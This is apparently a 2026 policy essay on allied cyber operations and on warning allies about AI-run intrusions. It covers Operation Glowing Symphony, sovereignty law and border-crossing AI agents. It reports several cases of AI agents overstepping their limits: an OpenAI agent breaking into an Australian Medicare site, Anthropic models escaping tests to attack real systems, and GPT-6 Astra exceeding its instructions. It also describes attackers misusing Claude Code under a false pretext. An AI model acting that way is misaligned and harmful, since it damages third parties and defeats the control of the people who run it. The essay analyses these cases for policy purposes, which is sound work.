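The pilots who fly past the radar risk their lives relying on a cyber attack that another country has described to them in one sentence. Intelligence partners are used to acting on a report, such as one that a ship will sail at midnight, without knowing its source. *Five good reasons* argues that a cyber attack is harder to take on trust, because its reliability, legality and side effects depend on technical details that the supplier wants to hide. If its failure would be disastrous, the air commander will probably prefer to bomb the radar.

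Frontier models could help with reliability, because they make it cheap to rehearse an attack many times. If an attack succeeds in all of *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate *f* that still fits the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. After 300 successes in a row, the upper limit would fall to 1 per cent. At the model's median cost of $168 a run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, much less than the price of an aircraft. The supplier could give the air commander this limit on the failure rate without revealing the tool. But the tests are reliable only if the copy of the radar's network is accurate, and the enemy may have changed a password since the intelligence was gathered.

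The US armed forces have a procedure that could produce such figures. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), in force since July, requires the services to test cyber weapons before use, so that commanders have a "measurable degree of confidence" in them. In an emergency, a regional commander may waive some but not all of the tests. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, only its head can grant the waiver. An ally that receives a success rate should therefore also ask which tests the Americans waived.

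AI puts an ally in a worse position when it comes to side effects. Whoever writes a conventional attack program can read its code, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so even the country that launches it doesn't know in advance which machines it will enter. The agent may also exceed its instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. A supplier could therefore promise in good faith that an attack will affect only the radar, and be wrong.

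Intelligence services particularly worry that one ally will disable a network that another is spying on, perhaps through the same flaw. Deconfliction means checking for this beforehand. If 15 other allies each had a 5 per cent chance of spying on a given target, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one was spying on it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. But checking requires each ally to reveal where it is spying. *Five good reasons* predicts that allies will skip the check and accept the risk of disrupting one another's spying.

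Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, lets two parties compare lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Britain and the United States could use it to find target addresses they have in common without revealing the others. The protection is only partial, because a match still reveals a secret target, and either partner could add guesses to its own list to see which ones match.

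### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented dispute between allies over an offensive operation concerns Operation Glowing Symphony, which US Cyber Command launched in late 2016 against Islamic State's media network. The group stored videos and magazines on rented servers around the world. According to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, American operators got into the network with phishing emails and concentrated on ten core accounts and servers. They deleted material, locked the group's staff out, and made some of the damage look like ordinary computer problems.

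Cyber Command had planned to start at the end of September. The Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host the material, including some European allies. When other American agencies learned that the military intended to act in those countries without telling them, the dispute went to the White House. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) reported that the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, along with the Director of National Intelligence, wanted to notify the countries, above all allies, because their agencies depended on allied governments for help with intelligence and policing. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, Cyber Command's chief Mike Rogers and General Joseph Dunford replied that the law didn't require notice and that the operation wouldn't harm bystanders. They also feared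 that a leak could warn the target and expose American methods.

Volz (2020) reports in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* that at least one agency formally objected. The order to proceed came on 8 November. The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six. Neither journalist establishes whether it had notified every country where it acted.

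Germany was the hardest case, with relations still strained by the revelation that the NSA had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019) recounts that Cyber Command wiped material from a server in Germany, and that the German government had some form of notice but was not asked for consent. Notice would have let the Germans copy the server first or warn that their own spies were watching it, but they could have refused only if asked for consent. They were unhappy that they had not been asked. One former American official understood why, and asked Nakashima to imagine the reaction if an ally did the same to servers in the United States.

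Cyber Command's staff later proposed a third option, which was to pass the locations of targets "to allied partners to take for action", according to an internal review quoted by HSToday. German police could then have seized the server under German law, without raising a question about sovereignty. But the United States would have had to release the intelligence that led to the server and accept Germany's pace.

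It is unclear whether the operation achieved enough to justify the quarrel that acting quickly caused. Cyber Command called it a success because it disrupted the group's work, and it did shut down the mobile app of the group's news agency. But about a month in, US intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, since the group restored the material or moved it elsewhere. Evan Kohlmann, a private researcher, saw a dip in propaganda, but it started in mid-October, some weeks before the operation did, so bombing in Syria probably explains at least part of it. American agencies could not agree even with full access to the evidence, so a German official with a brief notification had little chance of judging whether the operation was worth it.

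The American government instead responded to the delay by requiring less consultation between agencies before a cyber attack, in classified rules that President Trump approved in 2018. This gives the State Department fewer chances to speak up for allies. Ryan Duff, a former Cyber Command planner, told Vice that under the older rules foreign partners had sometimes commented on planned operations themselves.

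Smeets also points out that US military doctrine classes a server as "red" space if an adversary controls it, wherever it stands. If Russian military intelligence controlled a Dutch company's server in the Netherlands, American operators would treat it as enemy territory, while the Dutch government would still consider it Dutch. Smeets adds that adversaries can exploit this disagreement by routing their attacks through the allies that object most to American operations on their soil.

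### Hunting by invitation

Cyber Command's "hunt forward" teams also work inside allied networks but cause far less trouble because, as C4ISRNET notes, the host invites them. In 2022, one team spent three months searching Lithuania's defence and foreign ministry networks alongside Lithuanian staff.

| | Glowing Symphony in Germany | Hunt forward in Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | United States | Lithuania, by inviting the team |
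| What the host knew | that something would happen | which networks the team searched |
| What the Americans did | deleted material | looked for intruders |
| Who could stop it | United States | either country |

The invitation also gives both sides better information. The hosts watch the team work and learn what it finds on their networks, and the Americans see an adversary's tools before they reach the United States. This works only where the intruder is on a network whose owner can issue an invitation, and the host government cannot invite anyone into the attackers' own machines in another country.

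### The dispute over sovereignty

Allies disagree about consent partly because they disagree about the law. All NATO members accept that international law applies to cyber operations. That law forbids the use of force, with exceptions such as self-defence, and coercive intervention in another state's affairs, such as tampering with an election count. Most cyber operations are less serious than either, and allies disagree about whether a separate rule of sovereignty forbids some of them too.

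| State | Is there a separate rule? | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | yes | any unauthorised entry into French systems by a state |
| Germany (2021) | yes | physical effects or lost functions above a minimum |
| Canada (2022) | yes | effects that are more than negligible |
| United Kingdom (2018) | no | nothing, short of intervention or force |

If Cyber Command had wiped a server in Lyon instead, France could have called the break-in itself a breach of sovereignty. Germany would have considered how much damage the operation did, and might have judged the loss of some propaganda too minor to count as a breach. Britain would have considered the operation lawful unless it coerced the host state.

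NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations accepts that an operation short of force may breach sovereignty, but Britain recorded a reservation, so the members do not share one position. The Pentagon's chief lawyer took a view close to Britain's that year, finding too little consistent practice among states to conclude that international law generally bans such operations without consent. Taichman, a congressional adviser, similarly argues that sovereignty is a principle, not a rule that the United States could break. He adds that American law already limits such operations to proportionate responses. That may reassure Americans, but people in allied countries whose servers are disrupted have no say in American law.

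The British view is practical because terrorists and hackers rent servers wherever it suits them, and a strict rule would give each host country a veto. But it also leaves Britain with one less ground for complaint. If a foreign service secretly entered a British hospital's network and changed nothing, Britain's lawyers would have to find another rule that it broke, while France's could call the same act in Paris a breach. Most states have not committed themselves. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 that have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

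*Title 10 and Title 50 Issues When Computer Network Operations Impact Third Countries* (Chesney, 2018) explains that covert action by an intelligence agency must comply with the US Constitution and statutes, but that American law does not hold it to international law in the same way. Pentagon policy requires military operations to obey international law. The same deletion on a German server could therefore raise more legal questions in Washington if soldiers did it than if spies did.

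Lawyers often turn to the *Tallinn Manual*, a set of rules with commentary written by an international group of experts at the CCDCOE's invitation. The second edition, from 2017, treats sovereignty as a rule that states can break. The manual is not binding, and the CCDCOE stresses that it gives only the experts' views, not those of NATO or any state. Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, is also directing the third, according to the University of Reading. A new edition could record how states' positions have developed since 2017, but it could not settle the disagreement between Britain and France.

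### Helping with another state's operation

In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out when a state shares responsibility for helping another state commit an unlawful act. The helping state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it.

Suppose Britain tells the United States about an unpatched software flaw, knowing that American operators will use it to wipe a server in Germany. Britain clearly knows the circumstances. On the second condition, it would argue that it could lawfully have wiped the server itself, since it recognises no separate rule of sovereignty. But a court would apply its own reading of the law, and Britain's sincere belief would not protect it if the judges agreed with Germany that such a rule exists.

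SCEPVA raises the opposite difficulty, because the allies who benefit may know almost nothing about the attack. The member that carries it out judges its legality by its own reading of the law and is formally responsible for it. An air force that asked for a radar to be disabled, and never learned that the attack would run through a hospital's server, probably did not know enough to be held responsible. Secrecy gives the air force some legal protection but makes it less able to prevent the harm. Lawyers disagree about how far a government can rely on ignorance it chose. The public is unlikely to accept ignorance as an excuse if the hospital loses power during a NATO operation.

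### An agent that crosses a border in a second

All these rules assume that somebody knows where an operation will take place. Suppose that Russian hackers are attacking Danish waterworks from a server in Bulgaria. Denmark's cyber command launches an AI agent to disable the server. The agent finds that the hackers control the server through a hijacked machine at a freight company in Germany. It enters that machine, changes a setting and moves on to Bulgaria, all within a second. The server in Bulgaria goes down, but the freight company's booking system also goes down for a day.

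Denmark knew before the launch that the operation would involve Bulgaria, so it could have asked for consent. The Bulgarians might have agreed, refused or sent their own police. Asking Germany would have been harder, because no Danish officer knew that the route would cross it. Denmark could have ordered the agent to stop at every new border and wait while a human telephoned for consent. If the German duty officer took two hours to answer, the agent would have waited two hours to make a crossing that took one second.

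The wait matters less than that ratio suggests, because each step takes an agent moments but a whole operation takes much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to break through AISI's hardest range. Two more hours would seldom ruin a planned attack on a server that has been in the same place for weeks, but they could ruin a live pursuit, where the hackers might notice and disappear.

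For those cases Germany could give consent in advance. It might let certain allies' agents pass through machines on German soil if they change nothing, copy nothing, keep a full record and notify Berlin at once. Such agreements would have to be widespread to be of much use. If the signatory countries hosted a share *p* of the machines an agent might need, and the agent passed through *n* of those machines at random, the chance that it never left those countries would be *pⁿ*. For five machines, that is about 33 per cent if *p* is 80 per cent, and 77 per cent if *p* is 95 per cent. The agent would also need to know which country it was in, and the databases that match internet addresses to places are sometimes wrong, so it would still need an order to stop when unsure.

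Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their instructions, so Denmark could hardly avoid liability for the freight company's lost day by arguing that the software chose the route. Russia's attack would not excuse Denmark either, because a state may take otherwise unlawful countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, and Germany had done Denmark no wrong. Denmark could plead necessity only if its operation was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. That might cover an attack that would poison drinking water, but not one that would deface a website.

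Whether Germany has a legal claim depends on the sovereignty dispute. Under Germany's own view, it is unclear whether a day without bookings is serious enough to violate its sovereignty. Under Britain's view, Denmark broke no rule. Even if Germany has a claim, the company would probably need the German government to pursue it, because foreign armed forces are usually immune in another country's courts.

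NATO countries solved a version of this problem in a 1951 treaty. When one ally's troops cause damage on duty in another ally's territory, the host country handles the claim and usually pays 25 per cent, and the troops' own country pays the rest. The treaty would cover a Danish tank that hit the company's warehouse during an exercise, but not a Danish agent, because it applies only to forces physically in the host country. Extending the same split to cyber operations would compensate the company without anyone having to settle the sovereignty argument first, though Denmark would have to admit that the agent was its own.

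### Who has to approve

A host country would worry less if it knew that a human had approved the agent's entry into its networks. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on the subject, would not provide that reassurance. It requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 text covers non-lethal and even non-kinetic force, but it expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

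That version was still the latest in March, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, and whether a new text would keep the exclusion. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets, which would make the exclusion harder to defend.

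Other rules govern who may authorise an operation. In Canada, the defence minister authorises CSE's offensive operations, but the foreign minister must request or agree to them and so has a veto, which the State Department lacked in 2016. In Britain, hacking under the Investigatory Powers Act normally needs a minister's warrant and a judge's approval. Britain's policy on military AI also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but it is unclear what that means for a program that deletes files.

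None of these published rules requires a human to approve each step. A Canadian authorisation can last up to a year, and an agent could take millions of actions under a single pair of signatures. In *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, Chesney asks whether American authority for an operation could be delegated down the chain of command or even automated. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on thresholds for escalation and delegate authority in advance for fast-moving situations. That would at least make allies argue about the limits before an agent reached them, though delegating authority to an officer from one ally, such as Denmark, would still not amount to consent from another, such as Germany.

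Allies seem unlikely to agree on common rules soon. In 2024, 60 countries endorsed a blueprint for the responsible military use of AI. Kliman (2026) writes in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that Washington has since moved away from it, while European allies have generally been more cautious about AI in targeting. He suggests that allies start by agreeing on less contentious uses, such as cyber defence. Such an agreement would cover the team's work in Lithuania but not the deletion of files in Germany.

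A more modest step would be to tell the host country afterwards. American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. No published American rule requires the same notice to an ally when the operation took place on its territory.

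## Warning allies about AI-run intrusions and accidents

Private companies can also enter an ally's systems, sometimes without meaning to. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government in September. Between July and November, hackers used AI agents to break into government networks in Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere. Allies would have wanted an early warning of each intrusion, but whoever sends a warning has to work out what happened before sending it.

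### Telling a spy from a thief or an accident

States use AI agents to spy, and criminals use them to make money. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. In an accident, an agent that a company or government is running for some other purpose enters a system without anyone intending it to. OpenAI's agent, for example, was only supposed to research medical spending.

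Requests arriving at a victim's server can look the same whoever is behind them. OpenAI's agent sent commands through the Medicare site's public reporting page, read program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. A spy might have done the same, since a test file shows whether an intruder can make changes. Internet addresses don't help much either, because attackers and AI companies both rent cloud servers. On 5 December the FBI listed 102 addresses it had tied to AI-run attacks, but warned that cloud providers reassign them, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Attackers may also label their traffic "authorized" or "security-scan", as an honest tester might.

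An accident can easily pass for espionage, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 100 AI-run intrusions into government systems, 80 are criminal, 18 are the work of states and 2 are accidents. One victim finds that the intruder read files, destroyed nothing and asked for no money. If that is true of 10 per cent of the criminal intrusions, 90 per cent of the state ones and both accidents, it fits 8 criminal cases, about 16 state cases and 2 accidents. A state is the most likely culprit, but a victim who assumed one was responsible would be wrong about 10 times in 26.

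A sensible response in the first hour hardly depends on who or what is behind an intrusion. The FBI wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and let staff review the response later. A government needs to know the source when it has to decide whether to call the police, an AI company or a foreign ambassador.

### What only the AI company can see

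The company that runs the model usually has better evidence than the victim. It has the prompts, which are the instructions somebody gave the model. Its account records show who paid, where they logged in from and what else they did. If the agent ran on the company's own computers, the company also has a log of every step.

In the Medicare case, the instruction to research medical spending is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in. Prompts from outsiders are less reliable evidence of intent. Hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude they worked for a cyber security firm and were testing its clients' defences, when they were in fact attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see all of those attacks, while each victim could see only its own.

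These records may not last long. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, whereas OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through a service with a 30-day limit, the prompts might have been deleted before anyone looked for them. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has the prompts.

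### The hostile cases

Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign in its own records in mid-September and published a report in November. It had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. That share is weak evidence of who supplied the judgement, because choosing the target may be a single step. Some passwords that Claude listed as obtained did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

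Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its public report came about two months after it first noticed the campaign and left out technical traces that other defenders could have searched for. An ally whose organisations Anthropic had not notified therefore learned that such attacks were possible, but not how to check whether it had suffered one.

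The next prominent case was in Taiwan, where AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. Those figures come from Dream, an Israeli AI company, and appear in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm it. On 13 August, after the Financial Times had reported the attack, Taiwan's digital ministry acknowledged it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

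The ministry found that the hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents such as OpenClaw. Dream credited the agents with much of the work, but not all of it, though some experts called this the first fully autonomous attack on a government. It is also unclear who discovered the attack first. Dream reportedly did, while the ministry maintained that Taiwan had detected it and that the agencies had "handled" it, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). If Dream was first, Taiwan, which is outside the Five Eyes and the Network, got its best warning from a private company in another country.

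By December there were far more attacks, and officials were publishing less about each one. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. Victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five of these programs, including ARTEX and Cairn, and concludes that they make attacks faster and more widespread without changing the techniques. The FBI said the campaigns had been under way since at least October but named no victims or culprits, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

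Knowing that an attacker used ARTEX doesn't establish who the attacker is. Greig reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) that the FBI warned the program lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once, while Microsoft found evidence that prominent Chinese state groups were using it too. The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used AI to breach American agencies such as the FBI and the CIA, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). Greig also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, though nobody has shown that AI agents carried out all of them.

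Canada's foreign ministry discovered on 25 November that attackers had broken into its online export permit system. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the attackers appeared to have used AI-enabled tools (Jamaica Gleaner's *Canada confirms gov’t data stolen in cyberattack* (2026)), but the government did not identify them. She said about 125,000 documents were affected (SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026)). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI tools for an attack that disrupted the welfare and pensions department the same week.

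The European Commission had detected an AI-assisted attack on its systems on 22 October, almost five weeks before the Canadian discovery. ABC News' *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026) noted that Canada's first statement did not link its case to the European or British ones. Technical traces from the Commission's systems could have helped Canada look for the intruders weeks earlier if one group was behind all three attacks, and might still have helped a little if different groups used the same program. Outsiders don't know which is true, or what the Commission told Canada in private.

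### How the Medicare warning reached Canberra

The Medicare breach is the best-documented example of how an AI company warns a foreign government, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Most of the dates below, which are in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the final date in the list come from Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

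| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the flaw and tells ASD | 88 |
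| 19 September | the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. The company found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then took another 29 days to write to Australia. OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

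Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The company described a "security vulnerability" but also disclosed that one of its models had used the flaw to read files. Services Australia treated the message mainly as a vulnerability report and spent days confirming that the flaw was real. If the email had begun with the break-in, as an incident report would, staff might have asked at once what the agent had taken. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but the agency didn't contact the company for details until 12 days later.

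The delay seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. But the flaw stayed open for at least 83 days, and anybody else could have found it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response when the government made the breach public, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

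### Agents that escaped from tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four accidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic called this reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

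Such an accident is hard to spot in a test's log, because the test itself consists of break-ins and a model that treats a real company's server as simulated will describe it as part of the exercise. The tester has to check where the traffic went. In one of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers download ready-made code. Anyone who downloaded the package, in any country, was at risk, so Anthropic could not have warned them all by writing to one government. The repository's operators could remove the package and perhaps trace some of the downloads.

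AISI, a government body, knew that its test agents had acted against real people. It already worked with the NCSC, whose staff deal with foreign response teams every day, so it was better placed than a company to find the right person in another country. An ally judging AISI or Anthropic would need to know when the affected people and organisations heard, which the date of a public report does not show.

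### Three routes for a warning

If an American AI company finds that hackers have used its model to enter a Danish port's network, it could tell the US government and let it warn the Danish government. American agencies may know who the hackers are, and the Danes are more likely to believe a warning from an ally's government than one from a company they don't know. But if the agencies added secret intelligence to the warning, originator control would limit whom the Danes could tell. The US government might also delay the warning for its own reasons. The encryption finding took this route and reportedly stayed secret for months.

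The company could instead write directly to Denmark, as OpenAI wrote to Australia. This avoids American secrecy rules and politics, but the company has to find an address that somebody checks and convince them the message is genuine. It should probably write to the national response team as well as to the port. In Australia, ASD learned of the email five days after Services Australia received it, and could have learned of it the same day if OpenAI had copied ASD in.

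National response teams can also warn one another. They know each other's staff and can exchange technical traces without a minister's approval. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), CISA wrote its November alert with Canada's Cyber Centre. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026). However, CISA's alert contained no incident details or technical traces, and the FBI's list of addresses followed five days later. A response team also knows only what victims and companies have told it, so this route could not have helped Australia until OpenAI told somebody.

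The company can warn Denmark both through Washington and directly. If each route had a 30 per cent chance of failing to reach the right Danish official within a day, and the failures were independent, using both would cut the chance of failure to 9 per cent. The Danes might get two slightly different warnings, but that is a minor drawback.

### Who has to tell whom

Most existing rules on reporting intrusions put the duty on the victim. The EU's NIS2 directive sets a 24-hour deadline, and Australia gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours if the impact is significant. These rules are little use when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion, and the reports go to the victim's own government.

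A few rules do apply to AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cyber security breaches involving a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set a 15-day limit for reporting "critical safety incidents", but it defined them mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. Reports under these rules go to EU and Californian authorities, and none of the rules requires the company to notify the Australian government.

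Governments have weaker duties to one another. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets a member share what its investigators find without waiting for a request, but doesn't require it to. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in the Corfu Channel, because it must have known they were there. By analogy, a government that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking an ally might have to warn the ally. States disagree about whether such a duty binds them in cyberspace. Even if it does, the US government can't pass on information that a company hasn't given it.

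The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a closer model. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. A treaty adopted that September requires the country where such an accident happens to notify "forthwith" any others it may affect. No comparable treaty covers AI agents. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed an international technology stability board whose work would include helping countries report AI incidents. Australia's government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

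### Would a fixed deadline help?

OpenAI's explanation for its delay is the best argument for a deadline. An investigator can make a report more complete by waiting another week, and a company that fears embarrassment has an extra reason to wait. A two-stage rule like the one in NIS2 would remove that excuse, because the first message could be short and uncertain. If a rule had required OpenAI to send one within 24 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have heard about it four weeks earlier.

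A deadline for warnings would rarely save the first victim of a hostile campaign. Greig reports that Canadian officials have handled cases in which attackers chose a target and gained privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. But a deadline could save later victims. Suppose hackers attack 30 organisations at an even pace over 60 days, and the AI company notices on day 20. If it warns everyone a day later, 19 or 20 of the organisations still have time to prepare. If it takes 29 days, as OpenAI did, only five or six do.

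If the deadline for reporting an intrusion starts when the company discovers it, a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the intrusion. A deadline would therefore need a second rule requiring companies to monitor which systems their agents access.

That kind of monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose a company screens a billion agent runs, 100 of which entered an outside system. A detector that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent run in 100,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so just 1 per cent of its alerts would be real. Foreign response teams could not handle that many false alarms, especially now. Security firms told Reuters that they were seeing 30 to 100 per cent more breaches than a year earlier. People also already suspect attacks where there are none. According to Skinner,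 officials attributed most of the American technology outages of autumn 2026 to technical faults. The obvious answer is to count the warning deadline from when a person at the company confirms that an agent entered an outside system, and to limit how long an alert can wait for that check.

Liability is a harder problem. A company that reports its own agent's break-in is handing over evidence of what may be a crime, and Australia did announce that it would investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law. Aviation found a partial solution in the 1970s. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators decided that they would learn more from honest reports than from fines. Allies could offer AI companies similar protection from penalties for prompt reports of accidents, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. They would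 have to agree on it together, since an American promise would not stop an Australian prosecutor. (Who pays when an ally's military agent does the damage is a separate dispute.)

Investigators also have reason to dislike deadlines, because 30 warnings in a dozen countries may tip off the hackers, who might then delete evidence or move to a model that nobody monitors. A rule could let police or intelligence agencies ask for a short delay in hostile cases, but an agency could abuse this to keep watching the hackers while an ally's hospital remained exposed. This objection to deadlines hardly applies when the intruder is the company's own agent. OpenAI had no hackers to tip off in August, and it could have written to Australia on the day it confirmed the breach.

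## How wide the circle should be: proposals and objections

The allies have no permanent joint office for AI incidents, so OpenAI had no obvious place to write to in August 2026. Researchers have proposed several ways for allies to pool what they know about frontier models, and the proposals differ most in how many countries they would include.

### Three circles

The most ambitious proposal came in December 2024, when frontier models were still poor at hacking. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies prepare together for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Zelikow and his colleagues wrote the paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Philip Zelikow had directed the American commission on the 11 September attacks, and his co-author Eric Schmidt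 used to run Google.

Zelikow and colleagues describe three circles of cooperation. In the smallest, which would do the secret work, members would combine intelligence about adversaries with tests of the strongest models, and develop countermeasures. They would also build models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm", since that may be the best way to learn how to recognise and counter them. Zelikow and colleagues would start with the British and American AI institutes and then consider other allies on their merits. They advise against admitting the Five Eyes automatically, because that partnership grew up around intercepting communications, but they think its habits of protecting shared secrets are worth copying.

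A wider circle would include the countries that supply AI hardware, which outside China are mainly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. In one version, which the essay discusses without endorsing, leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI. AI institutes from many countries would also meet in this circle to agree on guidance, and China would be welcome. The widest circle is for scientific knowledge and is modeled on the panel of experts from 30 countries, including China, that writes an international report on AI safety.

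Separate circles would let Britain test a model in secret with the Americans and still discuss test methods with the Chinese. Similarly, allies that cooperate on nuclear weapons already belong to a wider group of nuclear suppliers.

Zelikow and colleagues accept civilian leadership of the small circle, partly because it may help keep political support in several countries. The body would not regulate companies, which might otherwise hesitate to show it their work. The essay relies for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law that lets the president pay companies to work on defence, claim scarce chips for that work and demand information. But the Act gives a British analyst no right to see the results. They warn that American arms export rules are "bound to obstruct multinational coalition work", and the order of June 2026 showed that the Commerce Department's separate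 rules can obstruct it too. The small circle would probably need relief from both.

The US government has since built something similar for itself. Executive Order 14409 created a classified procedure for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The order also provides for "trusted partners" with early access to the models. FAS fellows propose that the government publish its criteria for choosing these partners. Allies could then at least see whether a foreign body can qualify.

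Cooperation within a small circle can also break down. Britain and the United States worked together on the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely ended the exchange of nuclear secrets. The law delayed Britain and made it pay to repeat work the Americans had already done, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

### Two countries, or the agreements allies already have

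*Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper from June 2026, covers cooperation between just two countries. This requires few new institutions. AISI and CAISI could run more joint tests like those of Kimi K3 without a new law. Secret work would require cleared staff, secure computers and rules for handling companies' data, most of which the two countries' intelligence agencies already have. But cooperation between two countries ends when either loses interest, and it leaves Germany and Japan waiting for whatever the British and U.S. governments choose to release.

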